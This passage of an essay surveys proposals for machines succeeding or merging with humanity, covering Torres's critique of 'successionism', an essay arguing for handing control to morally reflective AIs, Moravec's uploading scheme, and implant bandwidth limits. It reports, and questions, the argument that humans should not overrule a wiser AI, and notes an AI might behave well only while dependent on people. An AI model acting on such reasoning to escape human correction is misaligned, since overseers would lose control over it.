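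In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the label is too narrow and criticises Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström for using it. In Torres's view, most of Silicon Valley's leading thinkers want posthumans to take over, but many want these to be transformed versions of themselves, with enhanced bodies or minds running on computers. They dislike successionism because it would leave them out. Some say that ordinary humans could live alongside the posthumans. Torres thinks this is implausible, since posthumans would have no use for people who took up land and energy.

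This correction is useful because someone can reject Faggella's machines and still hope for a future with no ordinary humans in it. But Torres calls people "pro-extinctionist" when they have only supported something that Torres expects to end in extinction. One example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that digital minds might help humanity transcend its physical limits but would also carry risks. Torres's prediction that Amodei's hopes would lead to extinction does not show that Amodei wants extinction.

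### Handing over decisions

A person can also want machines to run the world without wanting humans to die out. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes this case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought. The writer thinks AIs could become wiser and kinder than people, and could handle dangers that humans would be too slow to deal with. Almost every past society approved of terrible things, so humans are probably making serious moral mistakes now. One might be ignoring the suffering of digital minds, which could eventually vastly outnumber people.

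The essay sets conditions for the handover, including strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help judge. They should be willing to change their minds for good reasons but otherwise stable in what they want. They should first prove themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then advise humans on major decisions for a period. If the handover came early, humans should have a legal way to reverse it. People could keep the Solar System to run as they liked, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

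This plan sidelines humans, ideally with their agreement, but does not eliminate them. The writer still prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to what Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom", so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

The essay argues that letting humans overrule a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, but everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess. If an AI wanted to rebuild the natural world to reduce the suffering of wild animals, people might object to its aim as well as its plan, and we can't check its moral judgement by counting wins. The tests also have a weakness, because an AI, like Bostrom's pi calculator, might behave well only while it depended on people.

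The promise to leave the Solar System to humans also depends on the AIs' willingness to keep it. Under one route the essay suggests, digital minds would get the vote, and they would soon outnumber humans. Humans would then keep the Solar System, and their right to take back control, only for as long as the majority allowed it.

Some people in the industry reluctantly accept a future like this. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he preferred it to everyone dying.

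### Joining the machines

People who dislike both extinction and obedience may hope to become machines themselves. Moravec described a robot surgeon that removes a patient's brain layer by layer while the patient stays conscious throughout. It measures each neuron, replaces its function with a simulation, and then removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer.

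Moravec thought people converted into robots would be too dangerous to stay on Earth, because the laws he wanted to build into companies' software wouldn't bind them. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he proposed that anyone who joined the successors by converting beyond certain limits should give up their pension, their vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up home in space.

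The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a gentler merger of humans and machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect it to computers in the 2030s and make people millions of times more intelligent by 2045. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He has also signed up with Nectome, a company that aims to preserve customers' brains for later uploading.

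Nobody can upload a human mind to a computer yet. In 2024 scientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't record everything a brain needs to work, such as how strongly each connection responds.

Brain implants work on a small scale. Neuralink, Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its device reads brain signals through about 1,000 electrodes, and people with paralysis use it to control computers. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in a cursor test in 2024, while Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In a separate trial at the University of California, Davis, an implant turned a man's attempts to speak into text with 97.5% accuracy at about 32 words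 a minute, compared with around 150 for normal speech. These devices can be life-changing for someone who can't move or speak, but they offer a healthy person almost nothing that a keyboard doesn't.

Better electrodes might not change that much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. If that is right, the bottleneck is the brain, not the fingers. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 25 years to pass on one gigabyte, which computers exchange in seconds.

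A person merged with an AI might be slower than an AI alone. Suppose a job takes someone 100 minutes, and an implant lets an AI do 90 minutes' worth of it instantly. The merged worker finishes in ten minutes, while an AI that does the whole job at a hundred times human speed finishes in one. In chess, a human working with a program could for some years beat a stronger program playing alone, but eventually the human had nothing useful to add. Employers in a competitive economy would have the same reason to use the AI alone. People could still enhance themselves for pleasure, health or understanding, but that wouldn't keep them in charge.

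Uploading would remove the slow tissue altogether, but the upload might not be the same person. If a surgeon scanned the brain without damaging it, the patient could get up from the table while a digital copy with the same memories ran nearby. The patient would hardly agree to be killed because the copy was doing well. If the copy isn't the patient when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain would make it the patient. Moravec suggested that one version of a person might stay on Earth, altered to be happy there, while a bolder version left for space. The two would soon have different memories, and one could die while the other lived, so they can't be the same person.

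Gradual replacement seems safer because there is never a moment when two people exist. If swapping one neuron a second doesn't kill anyone, perhaps nothing important is lost by the end. But this is less convincing when the process is faster. Replacing the whole brain over ten years feels like survival, while replacing it in a second feels like making a copy, even though the final machine could be identical. Parfit argued that what matters is whether memories, plans and character continue, not whether the survivor is strictly the same person. Someone who agrees can regard uploading as nearly as good as living on, while anyone who disagrees will regard it as death. An experiment couldn't settle this, because the copy would remember going in for surgery and sincerely report that it had survived either way.

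Uploaded people would also need computers to run on. The Nation raises the question of who would own those computers and who would be allowed to join. Whoever controlled the hardware could pause, copy or delete the people on it, so an upload might depend on the owners even more than a retired human depends on a government. Billions of people might not want the change or be able to afford it, and they would still have to live alongside those who had changed.
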